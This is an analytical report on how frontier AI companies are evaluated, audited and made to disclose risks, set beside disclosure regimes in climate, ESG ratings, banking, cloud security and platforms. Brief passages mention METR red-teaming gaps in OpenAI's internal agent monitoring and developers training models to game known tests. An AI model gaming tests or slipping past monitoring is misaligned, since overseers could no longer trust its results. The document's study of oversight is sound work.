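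The October figures show how much such a survey can mislead readers about a company's overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress had only doubled. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them, and many of the extra experiments will produce nothing useful.

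### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers can check only part of METR's estimate. The benchmark figure depends on assumptions about task difficulty. Changing these assumptions gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez relays, argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, the speed-up is only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact.

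This argument is hard for outsiders to settle because, as METR put it, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows.

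Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about its research, and outsiders can't tell how far each redaction was meant to keep information from competitors. The redactions here don't seem to have been an attempt to hide the main finding, since METR was free to publish its alarming conclusion. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors even if it worries other people, so it isn't obvious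 which conclusion the company would have preferred.

Reviewers with deeper access can end up able to publish less of what they see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, a much stronger power than redaction. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions, but they had also seen far less information that Anthropic might have wanted to withhold.

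METR has also examined OpenAI from the inside. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), it reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI had used that July to monitor its internal AI agents.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An outside finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tracks what happened after government institutes, academics and independent evaluators published 449 evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

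For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

As with the White House study, missing public evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened. A company that retrained its model because of an evaluator's warning, but wrote only that it had "improved safeguards", would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%, instead of 14%. Published reports may also leave out some of the best cases, in which testers privately warn a company before launch and it fixes the problem before anybody writes about it.

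Companies may often fix flaws without announcing it, but this leaves customers who have read about a flaw unsure whether it is still there. A company could say in one line of its next model report whether it has fixed the flaw, without revealing how the fix works.

The researchers found a documented effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action. They compare this with sectors such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal rules for responding to findings and following them up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

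### What would assurance require?

Assurance is stronger than a review because an independent party states whether a company's claims are accurate and how confident it is in that conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the most advanced developers. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and would also judge their systems and practices against relevant standards.

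Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from more demand for audits. One also helped write the Belfer study. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the proposal.

METR's assessment of Anthropic came unusually close to an audit of this kind, though that was not METR's aim, so the two are worth comparing.

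| | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Training processes, use of computing power, governance records | Extensive, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Staff | Interviews | About 15 interviews, which left out especially sensitive topics |
| Models | Access to model internals where the audit needs it | Test scores for unreleased models, but no direct use of them |
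| Independence | Disclosed finances, standard terms, cooling-off periods between jobs | No fee, but AI companies supply METR with model access and tokens |
| Confidence | One of four assurance levels | A central estimate, a wide range and stated doubts |
| Publication | A standard report, redacted for the public if necessary | Conclusions in public, most of the key evidence redacted |

Auditors need access to more than the model, because safety can depend on things that a model test doesn't cover. Someone testing GPT-5.6 Sol through ordinary customer access could not have checked whether OpenAI's test environment was secure. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally, protects information and makes safety decisions. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

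An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies.

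METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations. NDTV reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models), which it also uses for its own research. It still depends on companies' invitations, so a company that disliked one assessment could decline to arrange another, and no law would require one before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

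The four assurance levels would show readers how much an auditor has taken on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, where auditors would have more access, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

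If they are right, no auditor can currently guarantee that a leading AI company isn't deceiving it. Even a good audit shows only that the company's claims held up on the evidence the auditor managed to see. Such an audit would still be much better than a box-ticking exercise, and it might well have caught the difference between the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report before publication.

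An audit also goes out of date. METR's review of that report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but appeared 16 weeks later. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each conclusion, and that a conclusion would lapse automatically when its conditions are no longer met. For example, a finding that a test environment is secure could lapse when the company puts a much more capable model into it.

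### Cost, secrecy and access

METR's assessment took 11 weeks and produced a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also took up much of the time of the two Anthropic researchers METR considered best informed on the subject. During those weeks, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A company that waited for an assessment this deep before every release would have to release models far less often.

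Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, in depth. Auditors would also carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. This is more practical, but each new model would get a shallower check than the company as a whole. For the largest developers, the delay would probably be a bigger problem than the expense. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder still, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if it grows too fast.

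Secrecy is a better reason to limit what the public sees than what auditors see. Under the proposal, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. This would answer most of McCandlish's objection, because a regulator isn't a competitor. thezvi suggests that Congress instead subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

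Companies could also weaken outside checks by withholding their models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Neither company had replied to a request for confirmation when the article appeared.

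If the report is accurate, the companies were not necessarily trying to escape scrutiny. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, since the companies are American. The request was only for a delay, and UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But a delay of a few weeks can keep an outside result out of the report a company publishes at launch, when most people read it.

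If a model report has no results from UK AISI, outsiders can't tell from it whether the company refused, a government intervened or the institute was busy. The Hiroshima questionnaire's yes-or-no question about national AI institutes doesn't help much, because a company that had stopped working with UK AISI could still truthfully answer yes if it worked with the American institute.

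## Do standard forms produce comparable reports in other fields?

METR and the government institutes examine one company or one model at a time, so anyone comparing several AI companies still relies mostly on what the companies write. Other industries have used standard forms for much longer, and researchers have measured how comparable some of the resulting reports are.

### Climate reports

CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, runs a yearly questionnaire on companies' emissions and the risks climate change poses to them. More than 22,000 companies responded in 2025, according to the consultancy Nexio Projects (2026).

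Many companies also follow the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an industry-led group. The recommendations sort climate information under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The headings are fixed, but a company can write one paragraph or ten pages under each, and it decides which risks are important enough to mention.

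Bingler, Kraus and Leippold explain that some headings are more useful to investors than others. Governance and risk management cover structures and procedures, such as which board committee discusses the climate. An investor needs a company's strategy and numbers to estimate how much the company could lose.

Their paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), examines whether companies disclosed more after the recommendations came out. They trained a language model on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences, then used it to find and sort climate information in six years of annual reports from over 800 companies that support the TCFD. The amount of information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, mostly in governance and risk management. The TCFD's own assessment, which marked each item as present or absent and included companies that didn't support the TCFD,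 showed a rise of 6 points. Bingler and colleagues concluded that companies may have only rearranged existing material under the new headings, and that their support was mostly cheap talk.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The language model measured how much companies wrote, and one table of emissions can be more informative than ten pages about committees. Some companies may also have put their numbers in a separate sustainability report. But neither point explains why the companies that wrote more wrote mostly about procedures.

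Companies answering CDP's questionnaire show a similar preference. CDP rebuilt the questionnaire in 2024 around a newer international standard, and CDP's *Scaling the Standard 2026* (2026) analyses 10,413 of the 2025 responses:

| Part of the questionnaire | Companies that answered every question |
|---|---|
| Governance | 88% |
| Risk management | 83% |
| Climate-related metrics | 31% |

Part of the gap may come from the number of questions. If companies answered each question 95% of the time, independently of the others, 77% would complete a part with five questions but only 36% would complete one with 20. The figures also measure only whether companies answered, not whether the answers were accurate or useful. Still, describing a committee is much easier than calculating emissions, and almost all the questions in the Hiroshima questionnaire are of the easier kind.

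In a later study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) looked for vague statements in the annual reports of large listed companies. Supporting the TCFD was associated with more vagueness. Only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies about their climate plans, was associated with less. Investors choose whom to press, so the engagement may not have caused the difference, but companies plausibly write more carefully when they expect follow-up questions.

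### Emissions in a common unit

Emissions should be easier to compare than descriptions of committees, because every company can report them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Most companies also follow the same standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. It divides emissions into Scope 1, from a company's own activities; Scope 2, from the energy it buys; and Scope 3, from everything else in its value chain, such as suppliers' factories and customers' use of its products. Scope 3 has 15 categories, each with a minimum list of activities to include.

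Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, tested how well this works with 56 technology companies. They corrected for three problems:

- a company gives different figures in its own report and in its answers to CDP
- it counts only some of the activities in a category
- it leaves out whole categories

The companies left about half of their total emissions, or 391 million tonnes a year, out of their own reports. CDP lets each company decide which of the 15 Scope 3 categories are relevant to it. By 2017, only a quarter of the companies that reported any Scope 3 figures to CDP had covered every category they considered relevant.

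The reported figures are a poor guide to which company emits more, because companies leave out very different shares of their emissions. The correction raised one company's total by 0.06% and another's 185-fold, and the median company's emissions roughly quadrupled. Klaaßen and Stoll's corrected totals are also estimates that assume companies report Scopes 1 and 2 fully, so the true gaps could be somewhat different.

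CDP's scores didn't solve the problem. When Klaaßen and Stoll wrote, CDP published each company's score without its emissions, and the score mainly reflected how the company managed its environmental impact, so a heavy emitter with good procedures could score well. An AI company could similarly score well on safety procedures while selling a riskier model than its competitors do.

### From voluntary to mandatory reporting

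Bingler and colleagues recommend making climate reporting mandatory. They point to France, which has required detailed climate-risk reporting from large financial institutions since 2016. French companies in their sample disclosed much more overall, including more about strategy and metrics. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one country. French companies may have differed in other ways, and the law covered only some of them.

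Many governments have since adopted a stricter common standard. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which took over the TCFD's work, issued two standards in June 2023. The climate standard, IFRS S2, requires companies to report emissions in all three scopes and to explain how they would cope with different climate scenarios. But as Mondaq's *International Sustainability And Climate Standards* explains, each company must still identify which information is material, meaning that omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. Two similar companies can therefore follow the same standard and disclose different things.

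By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards in some form and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). They have not all adopted the same rules:

- Brazil made reporting mandatory from January 2026, but in June it switched to "comply or explain", which lets a company opt out if it gives a reason.
- New Zealand has proposed a version with local changes that would not be mandatory until 2033.
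- The EU has its own standards, which also cover a company's effects on people and the environment, and it has greatly reduced the number of companies that must report.

Britain first proposed making the climate disclosures mandatory, then settled on a comply-or-explain rule for financial years starting in 2027 or later. Companies can leave out Scope 3 emissions for the first year, according to The Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026).

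These exceptions make the rules easier for companies to accept, but readers have to check which version each company followed. Investors seem to have noticed the problem. Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley survey of 900 institutional investors in which 64% rated the availability and consistency of data a very significant concern, up from 47% in 2025.

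American courts can also block mandatory reporting. On 9 November 2026, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped California from requiring reports on Scope 3 emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). The court let the state require figures for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which it considered commercial speech. It held that the other reports would compel noncommercial speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly. The case did not involve SB 53, but if judges applied the same distinction to AI, a state might find it easier to require companies to report test results than to require them to describe catastrophic risks.

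### Ratings that disagree

Investors who can't compare sustainability reports themselves can buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Like the compilers of AI indexes, rating agencies gather uneven information and turn it into a score.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation for credit ratings is 0.99. One ESG agency could put a company in the top tenth while another rated it below average.

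Agencies can disagree about scope, measurement or weight. They disagree about scope if one considers lobbying and another ignores it, and about measurement if one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases. They disagree about weight if they give the same scores for labour practices and safety but differ on which matters more.

A simplified example shows how Berg and colleagues separate these reasons. Agencies P and Q both rate two companies, Alder and Birch, on labour practices and safety, but only Q considers lobbying. A score of zero is average.

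| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices, according to P | +2 | −1 |
| Labour practices, according to Q | 0 | +1 |
| Safety, according to both | +1 | +1 |
| Lobbying, according to Q | −1 | +1 |

P multiplies the labour score by 0.6 and the safety score by 0.4. Q uses 0.4 for labour, 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for lobbying. P therefore rates Alder higher, at 1.6 to Birch's −0.2, while Q rates Birch higher, at 1.5 to Alder's 0.1.

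The researchers find the effect of scope by isolating the categories that only one agency covers, here lobbying. They find the effect of measurement by recalculating both agencies' ratings on the shared categories with identical weights, here 0.5 each. The remaining difference between the ratings is due to weight.

| | Alder | Birch | Alder minus Birch | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
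| P's rating minus Q's | 1.5 | −1.7 | 3.2 | 100% |
| Due to scope | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Due to measurement | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 63% |
| Due to weight | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 6% |

For the real agencies, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated each agency's weights statistically. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

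The split between measurement and scope depends partly on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had grouped only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between agencies, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. Another statistical method made scope about as important as measurement. Weight had a small effect either way, so agreeing on which subjects matter most would do little to make the ratings more similar.

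Agencies disagreed even about simple facts on the public record. Two agencies' scores for whether the same person is both chair and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. Agencies also tended to score a company consistently high or low across unrelated categories. This halo effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, perhaps because each analyst specialises in certain companies and forms a general opinion of them.

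Some errors cancel out when agencies combine many categories. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental ratings overall but only 0.36 for water. So an investor who cares about one issue can be worse off than one who wants a general impression. The same could be true of AI ratings, since a customer worried about one risk, such as data leaks, can't learn much about it from a company's overall safety score.

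Raters of AI companies already disagree, as SaferAI and AI Lab Watch did about Meta. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of this disagreement comes from differences in scope, measurement and weight, and there are still too few companies and ratings to do it well.

### Banks with the same table and different models

Banks have much stricter forms. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major economies, sets out in its Pillar 3 rules what large banks must publish about their risks. The Committee prescribes tables with fixed rows and columns for the numbers it considers essential. It allows a more flexible format for less central information, and management can add comments, as Banking Day's *Basel Committee releases revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* explains.

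One of the main numbers is the capital ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets. Capital is mostly money from shareholders, which can absorb losses. When assets are risk-weighted, a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Regulators let many large banks use their own models to decide how risky a loan is.

Suppose two banks each have $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of identical loans. One bank's model gives the loans an average risk weight of 50%, so its risk-weighted assets are $50 billion and its capital ratio is 10%. The other bank's model gives them 60%, so its ratio is 8.3%. Both banks have filled in the table correctly, but the first bank is no safer than the second.

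For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), supervisors had 32 large banks assess the same hypothetical loans, so any differences in the results had to come from the banks' methods. A separate analysis of real loans found that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights reflected real differences in what the banks held. Most of the rest came from differences in how banks and their supervisors applied the rules. For a few banks, these differences could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points.

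That is far closer agreement than ESG ratings have, but two percentage points is a lot when the whole ratio is 10%. Finding the problem took an exercise with identical loans, because readers couldn't have seen it in the published tables.

The Basel Committee has since reduced the problem. Its current disclosure standard requires banks that use their own models to also publish what their risk-weighted assets would be under the regulators' standard method. The standard method is cruder, but it gives readers one figure that every bank has calculated in roughly the same way. The Committee's rules also require the modelled total to be at least 72.5% of the standard one, though countries are phasing this in at different speeds.

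Most banks publish their Pillar 3 reports only as PDFs, which makes the data hard to collect and compare, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS consultation on standard format for machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosures* (2025). The Basel Committee proposed in December 2025 that banks also publish the numbers in a standard format that computers can easily read. AI companies' model reports have the same problem, and some are far longer than a bank's capital table.

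### Cloud security

The form most similar to the Hiroshima questionnaire is probably the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), run by an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance. Cloud providers use it to describe their security measures. The Alliance posts the answers in a public registry, STAR, so customers can read them instead of each sending the provider their own questionnaire.

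Version 4 has 261 questions, each linked to an item in a published list of security controls. Providers answer yes, no or not applicable, and mark whether the provider or the customer is responsible for the control. They can also describe how they carry it out. One question is whether the provider has procedures for independent parties to run regular penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. A provider can truthfully answer yes whether the testers found nothing or took over the whole system.

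The form is therefore good for finding gaps. A customer that needs a particular control can quickly rule out providers that admit they lack it. The form is less useful for choosing among providers that answer yes, because a yes doesn't show how well the control works, just as a tick for internal red-teaming doesn't show how good the red team is.

Unlike the OECD's site, STAR separates providers by who has checked them. At Level 1, a provider has only assessed itself, while at Level 2, an outside auditor has examined its controls, usually together with a widely used security certification or audit. Customers can see this difference without reading the provider's answers. In October 2025, the Alliance launched a version for AI, which is based on a list of 243 controls and also separates self-assessment from outside certification.

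There seems to be no independent study of how accurate the self-assessments are. The registry might make one possible, because some providers move from Level 1 to Level 2, and a researcher could compare their answers before and after the audit. Frequent changes from yes to no would suggest that self-assessments are too generous. But the study would probably miss the most exaggerated answers, since providers that exaggerate have less reason to seek an audit.

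### Online platforms

Of these regimes, the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest to what a law on AI risk reports might look like. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take measures against those risks. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results, although they can remove confidential information.

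The law specifies four broad groups of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to health, children and victims of gender-based violence. It doesn't prescribe a format, a scale for rating the risks or a set of measurements, so each platform decides how to report on them, much as companies answering version 1 of the Hiroshima questionnaire decide how to answer.

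Most of the first assessments came out in late November 2024. A coalition of European civil society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and found that platforms wrote mostly about harmful posts by users and much less about how their own design, such as their recommendation systems, could cause harm. American technology companies also tended to blame third parties when they described AI risks to investors. The coalition also complained that platforms listed many safety measures but gave little data on whether they worked. These groups campaign for stricter regulation, so they were likely to be critical, but anyone can check the reports for the missing data.

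The audits added a real check, but they didn't make platforms much easier to compare. Several of the first audits ended in a negative overall opinion, which the European Commission's rules require if a platform fails even one obligation. A platform with one minor failure can therefore get the same result as one with many serious failures. Auditors also had to interpret words such as "diligently" and "effective" without settled benchmarks. Because different firms audited different platforms, a stricter auditor could make a platform look worse than a less careful competitor.

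Platforms also have to publish figures on content moderation, which should be easier to compare than written accounts of risk. Since September 2023, the largest platforms have submitted a record of nearly every moderation decision to a public EU database. Amaury Trujillo and two colleagues analysed the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, and concluded that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure. They attributed part of the problem to the database's categories, which did not fully suit what the platforms had to report.

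Consistent records would still be hard to interpret. Platforms overwhelmingly justify their decisions by their own terms of service, which differ. If one platform removes a million posts and another removes 100,000, the first may have more harmful posts, stricter rules, better detection or more users. The number of removals is also a poor measure of safety, since a platform that prevented harmful posts would have fewer to remove.

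The Commission adopted standard templates for the transparency reports in November 2024. Platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026. The templates should make definitions and reporting periods more consistent, but they cover moderation figures and not risk assessments, where the platforms' reports differ most.

### Which conditions does AI reporting meet?

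In these fields, readers can compare reports more easily when companies use a common unit, cover the same things, follow an agreed method and report on the same period.

| Reports | Common unit | Fixed scope | Agreed method | Same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions data sent to CDP | Yes, tonnes | Partly; companies choose the relevant Scope 3 categories | Partly; companies choose among several methods | Roughly, yearly |
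| ESG ratings | No | No | No | Roughly, yearly |
| Banks' Pillar 3 tables | Yes, money and ratios | Yes | Yes for the standard method, no for banks' own models | Yes |
| Cloud security questionnaire | Only yes-or-no answers | Yes for the controls; providers choose which services to cover | No | No |
| Platforms' risk assessments | No | Broad groups of risk | No | Yearly |
| Platforms' moderation figures | Yes, numbers of decisions | Yes, under the new templates | Partly; each platform applies its own rules | Yes, under the new templates |
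| Hiroshima questionnaire, version 2.0 | Only ticks and text | Partly; a tick can refer to any one product | No | No |
| AI model reports | Sometimes, when companies use the same test | No | No | No; companies publish at launch |

The Hiroshima questionnaire most resembles the cloud security questionnaire, but it has no equivalent of Level 2. Its fixed questions are an improvement on free-form essays, though they mainly reduce what Berg and colleagues call differences in scope. Differences in measurement remain, because two companies can tick the same box and mean different things by it.

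A common unit isn't enough to make figures comparable without an agreed method, as with the technology companies' emissions. METR's time horizons are also all in hours, but they can depend heavily on how METR treats cheating.

AI companies could copy the banks' solution. Each developer would keep using the tests it considers best, but would also run one common test under fixed conditions and publish the results of both. Alternatively, a body such as UK AISI could give every leading model the same private test, as in the exercise with hypothetical loans. That would remove most differences in method, but every company would have to provide access to its model at about the same stage of development, and companies have no general duty to do so.

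A common reporting period may be harder to define for AI companies than for banks. A bank's balance sheet at the end of a quarter is still informative a month later. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released more than one model, so two reports from the same quarter could easily describe models from different generations. Comparing models at launch might be fairer than comparing companies on a fixed date.

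A standard test would also have disadvantages. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research on better ones. The objection is at least as strong for AI, because developers can train a model for a known test, and the test can become too easy within a year. Regularly replacing a private test would make it harder to manipulate, but would also make its results harder to compare over time.

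Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, suggests standardising what companies disclose about ESG but not how raters interpret it. For AI, the OECD or a legislature could require companies to report the same basic facts about every test they publish, much as the STREAM standard recommends for chemistry and biology tests. Readers could then tell whether two scores came from similar tests, though companies would still choose most of their tests and raters would still disagree about what the results mean.

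## Has reporting in other fields been accurate, and has it changed conduct?

Reports that are easy to compare can still be wrong. Accurate reports may not change anyone's behaviour, and changes in behaviour may not reduce the harm that made people want the reports. Researchers have examined accuracy, conduct and harm in four reporting schemes, which cover factory pollution, carbon emissions, surgery and minerals from a war zone. Outsiders can measure what the reports describe much more easily in some of these schemes than in others.

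### Toxic chemicals from American factories

The Toxics Release Inventory is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) public database of the toxic chemicals that American plants release. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than a certain amount of any of 581 listed chemicals must report each year how much of that chemical it released into the air, water or soil, according to *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release* gives a total of 4.25 billion pounds for that year, from 22,880 facilities.

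The first figures came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether they contained new information for journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and the share prices of reporting companies fell by more than movements in the wider market could explain. The average company lost $4.1 million in market value on the day of the release. The figures were evidently new to investors, but investors would have reacted the same way to inaccurate ones.

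Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. If that fall was real and disclosure caused it, the inventory was a remarkable success, since the law didn't require plants to release less.

One reason for doubt is that plants don't have to measure their releases directly. The National Academies explain that a plant can estimate them by subtracting the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. A small error in either amount can cause a large error in the estimate. If a plant buys 1,000 tons of a chemical, of which 980 tons end up in its products and 20 tons escape, overestimating the amount in its products by just 1% would lead it to report a release of about 10 tons instead of 20.

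The EPA telephones some plants to check their reports, including those with the largest releases or the largest changes from the previous year. These calls should catch many typing errors, but probably not an estimate that is too low but still plausible. Some plants also failed to report. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many of them, but they tended to be small polluters, so the totals hardly changed.

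The best test of accuracy is *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006), which compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA air monitors. Plants reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show similar ones.

A mismatch between reported emissions and monitor readings doesn't prove that a plant misreported, because monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from plants too small to report. If the reporting plants produce a fifth of a chemical in the local air and halve their emissions, the concentration falls by only 10%. But the monitor readings are closer to what people breathe, so even if the plants reported accurately, the reported falls are a poor guide to how much the harm fell.

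De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. Many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers that start with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. When the monitored concentrations of a chemical had this declining pattern, the reported emissions should have had it too. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid didn't, which suggests that some plants guessed or made up their figures. The test can't catch every kind of error, because the pattern would be almost the same if every plant halved its true figure.

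It is also hard to tell how much disclosure changed what plants did. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) describes a telephone survey of plants in which changes in operations and production levels accounted for part of the reported reductions. A plant that makes less will release less without becoming cleaner. Other environmental rules may also have contributed to the reductions. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, treats the idea that disclosure has an effect as a common belief that still needs testing.

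*Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) tested whether disclosure leads plants to cut emissions to avoid bad press. Among 25,523 plants, those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. But the emissions data came from the inventory itself, and a plant that fears bad press has a reason to report less as well as to release less.

### Carbon emissions of British companies

Since 2013, Britain has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They must report their total emissions from their own activities and the energy they buy (Scopes 1 and 2), and the ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. Directors who are reckless about complying can be fined.

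*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) had unusually good data for testing whether the British rule changed anything. Both before and after the rule, the European Union made factories and power stations in its carbon trading system report their emissions to a public register. Owners must surrender an allowance for each tonne, which gives them a reason to under-report, so accredited outsiders verify the figures. The researchers traced plants to their owners and compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018.

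The comparison group matters because emissions might have fallen anyway. Suppose emissions fell from 100 to 90 in the other countries and from 100 to 83 in Britain. The British companies would have emitted 17% less than before, but only about 8% less than if they had followed the others' trend (83 is 92% of 90). Downar and colleagues' actual estimate was also about 8%. The companies' profit margins did not change significantly.

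The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Calculations by plant and by company, with and without extra controls, give reductions of 7% to 9%, but Downar and colleagues' earlier working paper of the same title estimated 14% to 18%. The study included only 24 British companies, and the 2013 rules also required other environmental information, which could have had some effect. The study left out power stations because Britain raised their carbon price in the same year.

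The result is surprising because the rule revealed little new information. Each plant's emissions were already public, and more than two-thirds of the British companies were already giving information to CDP voluntarily. But to find a company's total, people had to look up every plant it owned. Downar and colleagues suggest that putting the total in the annual report exposed companies to more pressure from customers, employees and investors.

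There is a similar finding about American mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about financial reform, required companies to include mine accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, although a government agency already published them. Safety improved in those companies' mines.

The British study used the verified register, so it provides little evidence about whether the figures in annual reports were accurate. This makes its estimate of conduct more trustworthy, because a company could not produce the 8% reduction by changing how it filled in its annual report. But the study covered only Scope 1 emissions from plants in Europe, so a company could have lowered its measured emissions by closing an on-site power station and buying electricity instead, which moves emissions to Scope 2.

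The effect on the climate was small. The average British company in the sample emitted about 808,000 tonnes a year. An 8% cut by 24 such companies would total about 1.6 million tonnes, or 0.3% of Britain's emissions in 2014. Even that estimate may be too high, because a few very large emitters raise the average, and companies with more complex operations tended to cut less.

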